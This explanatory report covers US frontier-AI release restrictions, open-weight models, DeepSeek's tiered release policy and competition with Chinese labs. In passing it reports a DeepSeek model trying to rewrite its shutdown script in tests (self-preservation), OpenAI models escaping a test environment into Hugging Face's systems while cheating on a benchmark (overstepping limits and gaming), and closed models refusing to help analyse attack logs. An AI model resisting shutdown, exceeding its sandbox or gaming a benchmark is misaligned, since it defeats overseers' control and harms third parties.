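# How restrictions on frontier AI releases could affect open-weight models and competition with Chinese developers

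## What frontier restrictions and open-weight models are

A release restriction on frontier AI is any rule, government order or company decision that delays, limits or prevents public access to a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American laboratories, offer theirs as closed models, which users reach only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. Most of the capable ones are Chinese, such as the GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 models that Hedlin (2026) lists in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. When a government or a laboratory holds back an American closed model, those Chinese models remain available for download,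 and people disagree about whether the restriction helps or hurts them.

Which models count as frontier depends on the test. In November 2026 the Chinese technology group Alibaba announced that its Qwen4-Max scored near the top of coding benchmarks. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports more mixed results. Qwen4-Max got 75.7 on one coding test, DeepSWE, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. On another, Terminal-Bench, it got 48.5, against 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A rule for "frontier" models therefore has to name a measure, and the choice of measure will sometimes decide who falls under the rule.

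### Weights, and what publishing them allows

A language model produces text by putting its input through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers in that calculation that training adjusts. Training takes months and a great deal of money, but it produces a set of files that are easy to copy.

A working product needs inference code as well as weights. *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* (崔, 2026), in China's Science and Technology Daily, explains that the weights hold the abilities a model gained in training, while the inference code, which is separate software, governs how computing power turns those abilities into a service. The same weights can run quickly and cheaply on one system and slowly on another. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published part of its inference code for Huawei chips on 2 December 2026 but withheld other parts, including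 some of the software that spreads work across machines. "Open-weight" is therefore narrower than "open source" in its usual sense, because a developer can publish weights while keeping its training data and much of its engineering private.

Anyone who has the files can run the model, but the cost varies enormously. In August 2026, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 2.4 terabytes, nearly all of which must be in fast memory for the model to answer at a useful speed. The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). A model with 35 billion parameters, by contrast, takes up about 35 gigabytes, or about half that after compression, which a well-equipped personal computer can hold.

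Users can also modify the model. A company can train it further on its own documents or on a special task, producing a derivative model without sending its data to anyone. Users can remove the guardrails that the developer trained in, often easily, according to Hedlin. Other safeguards are filters on the provider's servers that check requests and answers, so people who download the weights go without them unless they build their own. The effect of these filters varies by model and by test. In tests by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40% of trials without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with the filters on, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

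The third freedom is redistribution, which depends on the licence. Alibaba released a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to download it, deploy it and use it commercially free of charge, according to 第一财经's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026). Such licences allow companies known as hosting providers to run other developers' models as a service. Many users rent an open-weight model from a hosting provider instead of downloading it, and the provider may be in a different country from the developer.

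A company that hosts a closed model controls the copies, so it can suspend an account, tighten a filter overnight or withdraw the model, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Publishing weights is permanent, because the developer can then do little more than take down its own download page. Published documents can be similarly hard to withdraw. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a summary of its policy on releasing risky models, and by the next day the summary had disappeared from its website. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) still described the contents, using copies that users had saved.

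This permanence is probably weaker in practice for the largest models. A 2.4-terabyte model can't be used without the machines to run it, and a government can order a hosting provider to stop running it. That would make the model much harder to use, though copies would still exist.

### Four Chinese developers

DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning model caused widespread surprise in January 2025. The company offers a hosted service and also publishes weights, mostly under the permissive MIT licence. Moonshot makes the Kimi models and published the weights of Kimi K3. Webster lists Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and GLM 5.2 among the open releases that officials in Beijing evidently found acceptable.

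Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, makes the GLM models and has moved towards hosting new models before publishing their weights. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that the company released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash in August 2026. In November, it released the larger GLM-5.4 to subscribers first and promised to publish the weights after "necessary safety hardening" (company launch post, quoted in Willison, *GLM-5.4*, 2026).

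Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, now divides its releases by size. It kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed at launch on 16 November 2026 and published those of the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B eighteen days later. Stan contrasts the closed flagship with earlier, open ones. But according to a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), the first Max model with published weights was Qwen3.8-Max in August. Alibaba's practice thus changed twice within about three months. The phrase "open-weight developer" can mislead, because companies decide about openness one model at a time.

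### Kinds of restriction

Of the restrictions in use or under discussion, only a training pause stops a laboratory from developing a model. Export licences, government testing, staged releases and decisions to withhold a model affect who can access it and when. The laboratory still has the model and can usually keep using it for its own research.

An export licence is a government's permission to supply a controlled item to foreigners. In AI, the familiar example is US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. A government can also require a licence for a model. The developer would then need permission before sending the weights abroad or, under a broader rule, before letting foreign customers use the hosted service.

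In government testing before release, officials examine a model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or help with weapons, before the public can use it. The White House testing framework is the current American example. How restrictive such a scheme is depends on how long it delays a release and whether officials can block it. Once a model's weights are published, a government with the necessary hardware can test it without the developer's cooperation, but a bad result comes too late to stop the release.

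In a staged release, the developer gives access to a few vetted users first and the public later. Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November, five days before the launch. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in a looser version of this process, since the first users were paying subscribers to its coding service. On 23 November the company said it would open the API, the interface through which other software calls the model, after a safety assessment and planned to publish the weights responsibly, according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). The API opened on 2 December, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). Hosting the model before publishing its weights has a good safety reason, because the company can see how people misuse the model while it can still respond.

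A company can also decide on its own to withhold a model or only its weights. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max. Anyone can pay to use the model, at $1.50 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words), but nobody outside the company can download it. Alibaba's reason is unclear because its announcement did not explain the closed weights. The company stressed safety at the launch and said it had removed training data aimed at boosting attack skills, but it could also have had the ordinary commercial motive of selling access to its flagship model.

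Two American developers recently paused or postponed training. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that it had paused training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Postponing it delays the next generation of models, but work on existing models can continue.

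Any comparison with China needs to distinguish between stopping development and stopping access. If a laboratory withholds a finished model for six months, open-weight models seem to catch up because the public compares them with an older closed model, though the laboratory's actual lead may not have shrunk. A six-month halt in training, however, can slow the laboratory's progress.

### Marginal risk

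Much of the argument over open weights is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. A model that can explain a well-known software flaw may look alarming in a test, yet add almost no risk if last year's free models explain it equally well. Estimates of marginal risk therefore depend heavily on which models and tools are chosen as the baseline.

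DeepSeek's December policy comes close to setting out a procedure for assessing marginal risk. The company considers hosting and publication separately and sorts each model into one of three tiers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). It assigns separate tiers for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, so a model can be in the lowest tier for biology and the highest for hacking.

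- L1: the model is weaker in that area than the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish the weights after its ordinary safety evaluation.
- L2: the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but stays below the frontier. Publication requires a further analysis against the company's "red lines" (levels of danger that it treats as unacceptable), measures to reduce the risk, and approval from an internal ethics committee.
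- L3: the model has reached the frontier. DeepSeek will not publish the weights unless it has documented a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking skill and the best closed model scores 80. A new model that scores 70 is in L2. If a competitor publishes the weights of a model that scores 72, the new model drops to L1 although nothing in it has changed. This illustrates the standard worry about marginal risk, which is that each release can look like a small step from the one before while the steps add up to a large increase. DeepSeek's red lines partly address this because they are meant as fixed limits, but they apply only from L2 upwards.

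The upper baseline can move too. DeepSeek bases its frontier reference on leading closed models available through an API, according to ChinaTechNews. If American restrictions keep the best closed models off the market, that reference will be lower than otherwise, and a Chinese model will reach L3 sooner. The restrictions could therefore make DeepSeek more cautious about releasing its own weights, at least on paper. It is unclear how firmly DeepSeek will apply the policy, because the company grades its own models, and 刘 doubts that voluntary commitments will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interest.

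A closed model and an open-weight model with the same capability score can also pose different risks, because only the closed model comes with filters and account bans. DeepSeek's policy accounts for this by requiring tests of open-weight candidates without service-level safeguards.

### Three routes from closed models to open ones

A restriction on a closed model can affect open-weight models if the law also covers them, if users switch to them, or if the restriction changes the capabilities their developers can draw on.

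A law covers open-weight models if it defines the models it applies to by capability, regardless of how users access them. The developer must then meet its duties before publishing the weights, because afterwards it can't cut off users by suspending their accounts. Hedlin therefore thinks open-weight models will likely need their own safety regime, and argues against the outright ban that some AI safety experts predict. The US also has little power to enforce its rules against a company in China that publishes weights online, but Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from doing so.

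Users may switch models even if the law does not change. Models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot are cheaper than American closed models, and customers can adapt them and run them on their own machines. A business that has lost access to a closed model, or fears that it might, has reason to switch if an open model does the job well enough. But it might choose a closed Chinese model such as Qwen4-Max instead, so a restriction could help Chinese developers while doing little for open-weight models.

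The supply of capability from closed models to open-weight ones is harder to observe. Open-weight developers can learn from closed models in several ways, including distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They cannot train on the outputs of a model they cannot query, so restricting access could slow open-weight models down. A training pause would more likely help open-weight models, because their developers could keep learning from the closed models already on sale while the next generation was delayed. Agreements could also increase the supply, and Hedlin proposes that closed laboratories sell distillation rights to American open-weight developers.

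These effects can work against each other, and they appear at different speeds. Customers can switch suppliers within days of losing a service, but a shortage of outputs to train on would show up only in models released months later. An early count of customers who switched could therefore make a restriction look better for open-weight developers than it turns out to be.

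## Should frontier rules cover open-weight models? The case on each side

In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary scheme for testing the most capable closed models from American companies before release. According to press reports, the scheme leaves out open-weight models. Some people want to keep that exemption, while others want the same test for every model above a set level of capability, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. The main parties on both sides say they oppose a ban on open weights, although fear of a ban drove much of the argument that summer.

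### The exemption in the White House framework

The scheme comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". A developer can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can help officials choose those partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or mention open weights.

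The exemption is in the framework that officials wrote to carry out the order. They finished it around 1 August and discussed it with leading AI companies three days later. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking and cybersecurity skills would go to the government for testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while SpaceX and Meta might not. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported much the same, citing three people familiar with the policy. Open-weight models could face review later if their capabilities jump, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which draws on American media. Chinese models, whether closed or open, seem to be outside the scheme.

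All of this rests on anonymous sources because the White House has kept the text private. In August it had no plans to release the text, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), and CBS News reported on 10 September that it still had not done so. No report of its publication had appeared by early December. In September, a coalition of more than 25 organisations from left and right wrote to the White House asking for the text. They complained, among other things, that officials had shown it to big companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Without the text, developers who benefit from the exemption can't tell what would end it.

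The scheme is officially voluntary, but executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem emerged later. An August article in Tech Policy Press called the framework "voluntary in name only", because a company that refuses could face export controls or another intervention. The exemption therefore spares open-weight developers a real burden.

A later agreement defines its scope differently, by company. On 29 September the White House announced a second executive order and an industry accord, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, are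 due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Meta and Nvidia both publish weights, so the auditors may look at some open-weight models. Developers outside the six, including all the Chinese ones, have not made these commitments.

### What the open letter asks for

On 24 July 2026, about a week before officials finished the framework, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The administration was then debating how to respond to Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed the following weekend, and Microsoft counted more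 than 270 signatories by the time the list closed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and help defenders against cyberattacks. They also argue that open weights create competition among developers, cloud providers and chipmakers, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control after release and modified versions are hard to trace. They ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to base protections on demonstrated harms.

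Most of this is an argument against prohibition. A company could sign the letter and still accept a government test before publishing its weights. OpenAI seems to hold roughly that combination of views. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both laboratories were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese advances were not a reason to oppose openness and called for a national framework for evaluating new models quickly. So the number of signatures is good evidence that the signatories oppose a ban, but much weaker evidence that they support the exemption.

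Commercial interests explain some of these positions, but not all. Nvidia gains from any model that creates demand for chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that nobody else can run. But Google and OpenAI signed even though they mostly sell closed models.

### Competition and user control

One economic argument against restricting open weights is that it would raise prices and reduce choice. A coalition quoted in a July Atlantic Council analysis warned that denying American startups models available abroad would entrench incumbents and act as a "tax on intelligence", while foreign competitors kept using the same models. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, makes a related charge of regulatory capture, saying that safety rules could protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

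Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) responds to the opposite economic worry, raised by Dean Ball of OpenAI, that cheap open models will destroy the investment that frontier development needs. The article argues that customers who switch have decided the frontier model is not worth its premium, which is ordinary competition. This argument is incomplete, because a developer that learns from a competitor's outputs can charge less partly because the competitor paid for the research. Customers' switching therefore doesn't show that the research was not worth funding. The article finds more plausible the trade argument that a state-backed competitor might sell below cost to damage an American industry. That would be a reason for trade measures against particular companies, but it would not help officials judge whether a model is dangerous.

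These arguments carry less weight against a test than against a ban. A review of up to 30 days takes some staff time and perhaps loses the developer a month of sales, which is unlikely to decide who wins a market. A better argument for the exemption is that the same test could delay a closed model but stop an open one. If a closed model does badly, its developer can add filters, restrict the model to vetted customers and go ahead. An open-weight developer can't do either once the weights are out, so it may have to retrain the model or keep the weights private. Supporters of coverage can answer that open developers really do have fewer ways to limit the danger, but a rule with identical wording would still be harder on them.

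Supporters also argue that open weights give users control. A customer who holds the weights, such as a hospital, can keep using the model if the supplier raises prices or withdraws the service. Safety critics object to the same property, because it also means no company can take the model away from a criminal. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on what the model can do.

### A safe harbor in return for open weights

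In October, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposed a way to get more American open-weight models without exempting them from scrutiny. The leading laboratories already want Congress to give them an antitrust safe harbor, which would protect them from competition law when they cooperate on security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, a laboratory that claimed this protection would have to commit to releasing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule. Each version would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release.

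The safe harbor protects laboratories from antitrust liability but doesn't change safety rules. Despite its name, it is closer to the case for testing open models than to the case for exempting them. The proposal calls for a release schedule because American open releases are now voluntary and occasional, so businesses can't plan around the next one, and many choose Chinese models instead. It also predicts that competition among hosting providers will push prices towards the cost of computing.

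The trade has at least two weaknesses. It is optional, so a laboratory that earns more from exclusive access than it would gain from cooperating can turn it down. The schedule could also conflict with the evaluation. If a laboratory has promised a release by March and the evaluators find a serious problem in February, either the laboratory misses the deadline or the model is released despite the problem, and the deadline puts pressure on the evaluators. Letting the laboratory release an older or smaller model instead would ease this, but it wouldn't help a customer who had planned around the stronger one.

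### Security research

Supporters of open weights can point to one concrete case from July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face then wanted to use AI to analyse the attack logs. According to Axios, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself. In a blog post for the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group it launched that month, Nvidia argued more generally that defenders who can't inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own machines will be slower to respond when speed matters most.

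The incident shows that a victim of an attack can need a capable model without a provider's filters, but not that developers should be able to publish such models untested. Hugging Face used models that were already available, and unless they were very new, a month's review before their release would have made no difference by July. The case against a ban is strong, though. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

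Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) disputes the general claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence against it would take years even in the best case. By contrast, a defender who uses the same model to find a software flaw can sometimes fix it within hours.

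If Amodei is right, the defenders' argument could hold for hacking and fail for biology. The executive order fits poorly with that conclusion because it sets its threshold by cyber capabilities alone. It tests for hacking, where open access helps defenders most, but leaves out biology, where the case for openness is weakest. A model with alarming biological knowledge and mediocre hacking skills, whether open or closed, would not be a covered frontier model under the order.

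The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* replies that getting the text is not the main obstacle to making a biological or chemical weapon. An attacker also needs hands-on skill, a laboratory, materials and equipment, and has to get past procurement controls and DNA order screening. It adds that closed models can supply much of the same text, and that foreign open models will remain available whatever the US does. The first point is serious, but it would justify worrying less about closed models too, so it gives no reason to test one kind and exempt the other.

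### The burden on small developers

Compliance is a greater burden, relative to size, for a volunteer project than for a large company with lawyers. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, gives the example of a 2025 California law that required operating systems to collect each user's age and pass an age range to applications. Apple and Microsoft run account systems that could do this, but many versions of Linux, a free operating system, have no central accounts, and volunteers maintain some of these versions. After open-source groups objected, legislators revised the law to stop treating people who distribute freely modifiable software as operating-system providers.

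Slater argues that duties should match what a developer knows and controls, so open developers would still have some. A company that trains a model can test it before release, for example, but cannot monitor what people do with downloaded copies.

A capability threshold would address most of the concern about small developers. Anthropic wants mandatory tests only for sufficiently capable models, and supports entirely exempting less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. Small developers can rarely afford to train a frontier model from scratch. Since a threshold would already protect small projects, open or closed, a separate exemption for open weights would add protection only for companies with powerful models.

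Derivative models are difficult to cover. Three people can take a frontier-level Chinese model, train it further on legal documents and publish the result. Their model would exceed any threshold that the original did, though they know much less about it than Moonshot or Z.ai does. A rule based only on capability would give them the same obligations as the original developer. Under Slater's principle, they would be responsible for their changes, and a similar rule seems necessary to make coverage workable.

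### Why others want one rule

The Tech Policy Press article argues against the exemption because any reason the government has to supervise the safety of closed models also applies to open ones. If officials want to know before release whether a model can hack into a bank, they have just as much reason to want to know when the developer plans to publish the weights.

Safety testing arguably matters more for open-weight models, as Amodei points out, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. He favours mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and would use the results to judge whether an open model poses extra risk. He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, since the people who plan attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

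Others hold this view less explicitly. OpenAI asks for evaluation within a national framework but has not said how open-weight models would fit into it. In August it hosted an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread within months as models around the world improve. In Congress, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, under which government evaluators would test models before deployment and the Commerce Secretary could block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions no exception for open weights, so the sponsors support covering them only by implication. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, though Axios pointed out that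 there were no detailed American standards.

Testing open models can be useful even though users can strip out the guardrails, sometimes within minutes. The common objection that this makes testing pointless applies only to tests of the guardrails themselves. Evaluators can also measure what a model can do without them, as DeepSeek's December policy requires for its own open-weight candidates. Removing the guardrails matters only if the model is dangerous without them, and this kind of test lets officials find that out before anyone can download it.

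The signatories of the open letter also reply that closed models are not reliably safe either. Intruders can breach a company's systems, and a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. The Hugging Face break-in supports this point, since the models responsible belonged to a closed laboratory. This is a good argument for supervising closed laboratories more closely, but not for supervising open ones less.

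### Where the risk and the costs go

Supporters of coverage also worry about substitution. If officials test closed models but not open ones, a person with bad intentions can use an open one, and the rule will have moved the risk without removing much of it. Substitution is also an argument against coverage. If the US tests its own open-weight models and some American developers stop publishing them, anyone who wants an open model can download a Chinese one, about which American officials know less and whose developer they can't easily question. Hedlin argues that abandoning the open-weight market to China would worsen the safety risks for this reason. He also argues that if the US proposed safety rules for open-weight models without having any capable enough to fall under them, China could see the proposal as an attempt to cripple its industry. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* likewise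 blames fear of open models for ceding ground to China.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, which would require the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation might be possible on biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too. Until there is such an agreement, covering American open-weight models would reduce only the dangers that Chinese models don't also pose. Those may be a small share of the total at present, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

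Another argument for covering open-weight models is fairness between competitors. OpenAI delayed its latest group of models while the administration finished the framework, according to Ramkumar, and no open-weight developer had to wait for the same reason. Closed laboratories thus pay for tests and lose time, while competitors with similar products may do neither. The Atlantic Council discusses a possible ban on Chinese open models in terms of technology neutrality, the principle that federal law should apply equally to different technologies. Applied consistently, that principle is also an argument against exempting open weights.

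The reply is that closed laboratories get some benefits in return for the burden. They saw the framework when others did not, they can help choose the trusted partners who get early access, and some customers will presumably value a model that the government has examined. They also charge for access, so they are better able to pay for testing than a developer that gives its model away. I would give this last point little weight for Alibaba or Meta, since neither is short of money, but it is a fair one for an American startup that publishes weights.

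### Marginal risk when the best closed models are unavailable

The best argument for the exemption is probably that open-weight models add little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing models already pose. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best closed model on sale scores 80 on a test of hacking skill and a new open-weight model scores 70. An attacker who can already use the closed model gains little from the open one, so testing the open one would use evaluators' time on a danger that already exists. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the top American ones in August. By this argument, it makes sense to test the most capable models and exempt the ones behind them.

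The example assumes the attacker can get the closed model's full help. If filters and account bans limit attackers to what a model scoring 50 could do for them, the open model adds 20 points of usable skill even though it is behind the frontier. The refusals that Hugging Face met suggest that the filters have some effect. Supporters of the exemption cite those refusals to show that defenders need open models, which is hard to reconcile with their argument that closed models already offer attackers much the same help. The two claims could both be true if determined attackers trick the filters while honest defenders accept a refusal. But that needs evidence, and it would mean that the safeguards on closed models are failing at their main purpose, which is to stop attackers.

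The argument that open-weight models don't need testing because they are behind the frontier also weakens as the gap closes. R Street puts Z.ai's GLM 5.2 within one percentage point of leading American models, at about a fifth of the price. The gap may be wider in hacking, where Hedlin cites a July estimate by the British government of four to seven months.

The marginal-risk argument no longer supports exempting open-weight models when the most capable closed models are off the market. Suppose a laboratory shares a model that scores 90 only with trusted partners, the best closed model on sale scores 80, and the best open-weight model scores 75. If an order or a safety problem then forces the model that scores 80 off the market, the remaining closed models score 70 at most. The open-weight model is now the most capable one available to the public. Although unchanged, it adds five points to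 what an attacker could otherwise use, and more if the filters on the closed models work.

A 30-day review would not normally be enough to cause this if open models trail by four months or more. However, the executive order's 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the public may wait much longer. A long staged release or a suspension could delay a closed model long enough for open models to catch up. An exemption that depends on open models being behind is therefore least justified when restrictions on closed models are tightest.

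Officials could respond by reviewing open-weight models once they catch up, as Xinhua's report suggests they might. But officials would need to know that a model had caught up before its developer published the weights, so the developer would have to notify them, or at least run an agreed test, while still formally exempt. The framework also doesn't define "state of the art". If officials compare an open model with every model that laboratories hold, including unreleased ones, it may never qualify for review. If they compare it only with models the public can use, it could qualify as soon as a closed model is withdrawn.

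Holding back that open-weight model would hurt defenders outside the circle of trusted partners, because it would also be the best model available to them. The order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, which would reduce the harm if officials follow through. The model that becomes the best available would probably be Chinese, in which case a test for American open-weight developers would not delay it.

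## Do restrictions help Chinese labs? The case on each side

A U.S. testing requirement or export order does not bind DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or Alibaba, so anyone who wants to restrict American models has to explain how that would affect competition with China. Critics think each restriction helps Chinese developers win customers and, in time, the technical lead. Others think a restriction need not shrink the American lead much and may even protect it. Few people on either side support or oppose every restriction. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, oppose export controls on both chips and models but want stronger safety rules at home. Dario Amodei wants tighter chip controls and wants the government to have the power to block releases, including his own company's.

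### How a restriction could cede ground

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the order did lasting harm to trust in American AI, even though the government later reversed it. Customers build products on commercial models, and in their view foreign governments and businesses now see relying on American ones as a risk because Washington can suddenly make them unavailable. These customers look for a supplier that American officials can't cut off, and the easiest to find are Chinese developers that publish their weights.

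As evidence, they cite Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 the next day with a promise of borderless access, and the national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates that build on Alibaba's Qwen. Neither example shows customers leaving because of the order. Z.ai can't have trained a model in a day, though it may have chosen the date and the slogan with Anthropic in mind. Developers in Singapore and the Emirates picked Qwen in 2025, before the US government restricted any model. The argument is still plausible, because a buyer who has seen one model withdrawn has good reason to keep a second supplier.

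If the aim was to keep Fable 5 away from China, the order mostly affected the wrong customers. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that since September 2025 the company had refused to serve China or any company with majority owners based there. The foreign customers who lost access because of the order were therefore mostly in other countries, including American allies. The official reason for the order was a possible jailbreak, a way around the model's guardrails against hacking. But Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites a Semafor report that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access despite Anthropic's ban.

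A ban on foreign nationals can also slow research, since it covers the laboratory's own foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born. Some of them will have become American citizens and would not be covered, but a ban would still keep many engineers from using the model they had helped to build.

The same two authors see chip controls, which the US has imposed since October 2022, as a warning. In their account, the controls pushed Chinese laboratories into building a cheaper, self-sufficient set of tools and models, which they then gave away. After three years of tightening, the gap had narrowed. Nobody knows how narrow it would be if Chinese laboratories had been free to buy the chips, so the narrowing does not show that the controls failed. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, calls the same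 controls a major contributor to the American lead. A May 2026 Anthropic paper on two scenarios for 2028 attributes the small size of that lead to evasion of the controls and to distillation. If that is right, the remedy is better enforcement. Both accounts are consistent with a narrow gap, so its size can't show which is correct.

Restrictions can also help competitors through delay alone, even if they frighten no one. In June 2026, the writer Ramez Naam and the AI commentator Andrew Curran argued that slow American releases let open models catch up. In a hypothetical example, a closed laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in February, and an open-weight developer matches it in September. Open models then trail the best publicly available model by seven months (the public gap) and the best model any laboratory holds by eight (the internal gap). If testing delays the closed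 model's release until June and the open-weight developer still finishes in September, the public gap falls to three months, while the internal gap stays at eight. The closed laboratory then has three months instead of seven to sell the model before an open one matches it, so it earns less to spend on its next model.

The example assumes that the open-weight developer doesn't need the closed model. If it has to train on the closed model's outputs, a four-month delay could push the open model's release from September to the following January. The public gap would return to seven months, and the internal gap would grow to twelve. Whether delay helps open models therefore depends heavily on how much their developers learn from closed models already on sale.

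Cheap open models could gain ground even if frontier releases are not delayed. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Center for Strategic and International Studies), warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. This could happen if a good-enough model can do the work most customers have. They would choose by price and control, software makers would build their tools around the most widely used models, and the frontier laboratories would keep only the customers who need the best. A restriction would speed this up by making the best model harder to get, but lifting it would not stop the shift because open models would still be cheaper.

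### How a restriction could protect a lead

In his June essay, published shortly before the order against his company, Amodei objects to treating AI as a tool of trade policy for spreading American technology around the world. He expects AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power. In his example, a government with a data centre equivalent to 100 million geniuses could put 10 million to work on military strategy and another 10 million on making drones. He says a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. On that view, losing some foreign customers matters much less than letting a rival have the model.

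If a lab withholds a model, competitors can't train on its outputs (distillation), and outsiders can't use it to attack a power grid. Anthropic, which sells closed models, argued in May that the US and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of religious dogmatism on the subject, including an unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. Anthropic's forecast also depends on Chinese labs not being able to replace what they now get from American models and chips.

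The laboratory can still use the model internally before releasing it. Amodei (2026) wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. A model that the public can't use can still speed up research on its successor, so the laboratory's real lead may even grow before the release.

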